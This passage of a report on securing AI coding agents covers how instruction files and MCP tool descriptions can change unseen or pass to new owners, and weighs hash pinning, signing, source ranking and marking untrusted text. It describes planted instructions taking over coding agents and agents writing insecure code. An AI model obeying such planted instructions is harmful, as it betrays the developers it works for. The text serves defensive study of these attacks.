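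There is little sign that developers discuss changes to instruction files in detail. Dos Santos and colleagues examined 383 pull requests that changed the instruction files in their sample. Only 17 contained a relevant discussion between people, and only two of those discussed one of the six faults. In one of the two, the developers cut a file from 598 lines to 149. The 366 pull requests without a relevant discussion may still have been reviewed, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

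Tool descriptions usually change outside the company's repository. Li and Gao found that the applications they tested fetch new tool metadata, for example after a restart, without validating it. A common launch command also downloads a server's most recent release if the configuration specifies the latest version. In one of the two display styles they found, the application shows little more than the server's name and whether it is connected, so a developer using it wouldn't see that a description had changed.

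The address behind a familiar name can also pass to someone else. In the four registries that only link to servers, Li and Gao found 516 listings whose GitHub address a stranger could have taken over. A developer who trusted the original author would have no reason to suspect the new owner.

A hash can reveal such changes. It is a short string computed from a piece of text, and practically any change to the text produces a different string. Controlling changes to the `find_invoices` tool this way would take four steps:

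1. A developer reads the tool's name, description and input schema, including the descriptions of its parameters, and approves them.
2. The harness stores a hash of all this text.
3. Each time the server sends its list of tools, the harness computes the hash again and compares the two.
4. If they differ, the harness keeps the tool out of the context, shows the developer what has changed and asks for a new approval.

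According to Rostamzadeh and colleagues, the scanner MCP-Scan supports a form of hash checking called tool pinning. Unlike the protocol's own change notices, a hash check doesn't rely on the server to report changes.

A matching hash shows only that the text is the same as before. If the developer approved a misleading description, it will still pass the check. A remote server's operator can also replace the server's code at any time, so its behaviour can change while the description stays the same. Rostamzadeh and colleagues use this case to show why checking descriptions at approval needs a second defence while the tool is running.

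When a server runs on the developer's own computer, pinning the package version also keeps the main program from changing, though the other packages it depends on may still change. But the company no longer receives security fixes automatically, so someone has to look for new versions and approve them.

Wang and colleagues describe a design in which developers cryptographically sign their tool definitions and each new version requires fresh approval. A valid signature shows that the text came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the holder is honest or the description accurate. In their 2025 survey, they note that MCP implementations did not require versions to be signed or changes to be audited at the time.

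Renewed approval also works only if people read what they approve. If a server's developer rewords descriptions every week, the company's staff may soon click "approve" out of habit. Showing them only the changed words would help, as would connecting fewer servers.

### Telling the model where text came from

Some outside text has to enter the context, since an agent can't fix a bug without reading the bug report. Another group of defences therefore uses information about where that text came from to influence how the model treats it.

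One method is to train the model to rank its sources. For instance, a training conversation may include a tool result with an instruction that contradicts the user's request, and the training rewards responses that follow the user. The trained model should then give more weight to instructions from the developer and user than to those in tool results.

The ranking is only as reliable as the labels the harness provides. Claude Code, for example, gives an outside contributor's rule in CLAUDE.md the same role as the developer's own request. A more accurate label would have to use Git's authorship record, or at least distinguish reviewed files from unreviewed ones.

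The other method is to mark untrusted text. The harness can put a web page or bug report between special markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as information, not as instructions. Zhang and colleagues recommend that MCP servers record where outside text came from and separate it from the server's own text. They also advise returning only an identifier or a count when that is enough. Of the 143 tools that MCPSEC flagged, 132 did nothing to filter outside text.

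Marking text as information suits bug reports better than instruction files or tool descriptions, which are useful only if the model acts on them. If the harness marked all of AGENTS.md this way, the agent might also ignore the rule about which package manager to use. The company would need finer distinctions, such as letting the file set conventions but not remove security checks, and the model would have to recognise which rules set conventions and which remove checks.

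Both methods also target cases where the model obeys instructions it should reject, while much of the insecure code in earlier experiments came from the model imitating existing code. A function without a permission check contains no instruction to reject. A label saying that nobody had reviewed the function could still help, but only if the model responded by looking for a better example or adding the check itself. Sun, Gadey and their colleagues did not test such labels.

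Planted instructions still take over some coding agents, as *AutoRedClaw* found with Codex and Claude Code. It tested whole products, so its results don't show how much ranking or marking contributes.

The closest evidence on the code itself comes from the test by Santos de Moura and colleagues, in which agents could recognise a malicious instruction file and still write insecure code. Labelling a source as untrusted would give the agent the same information sooner, but may not make the code any safer.
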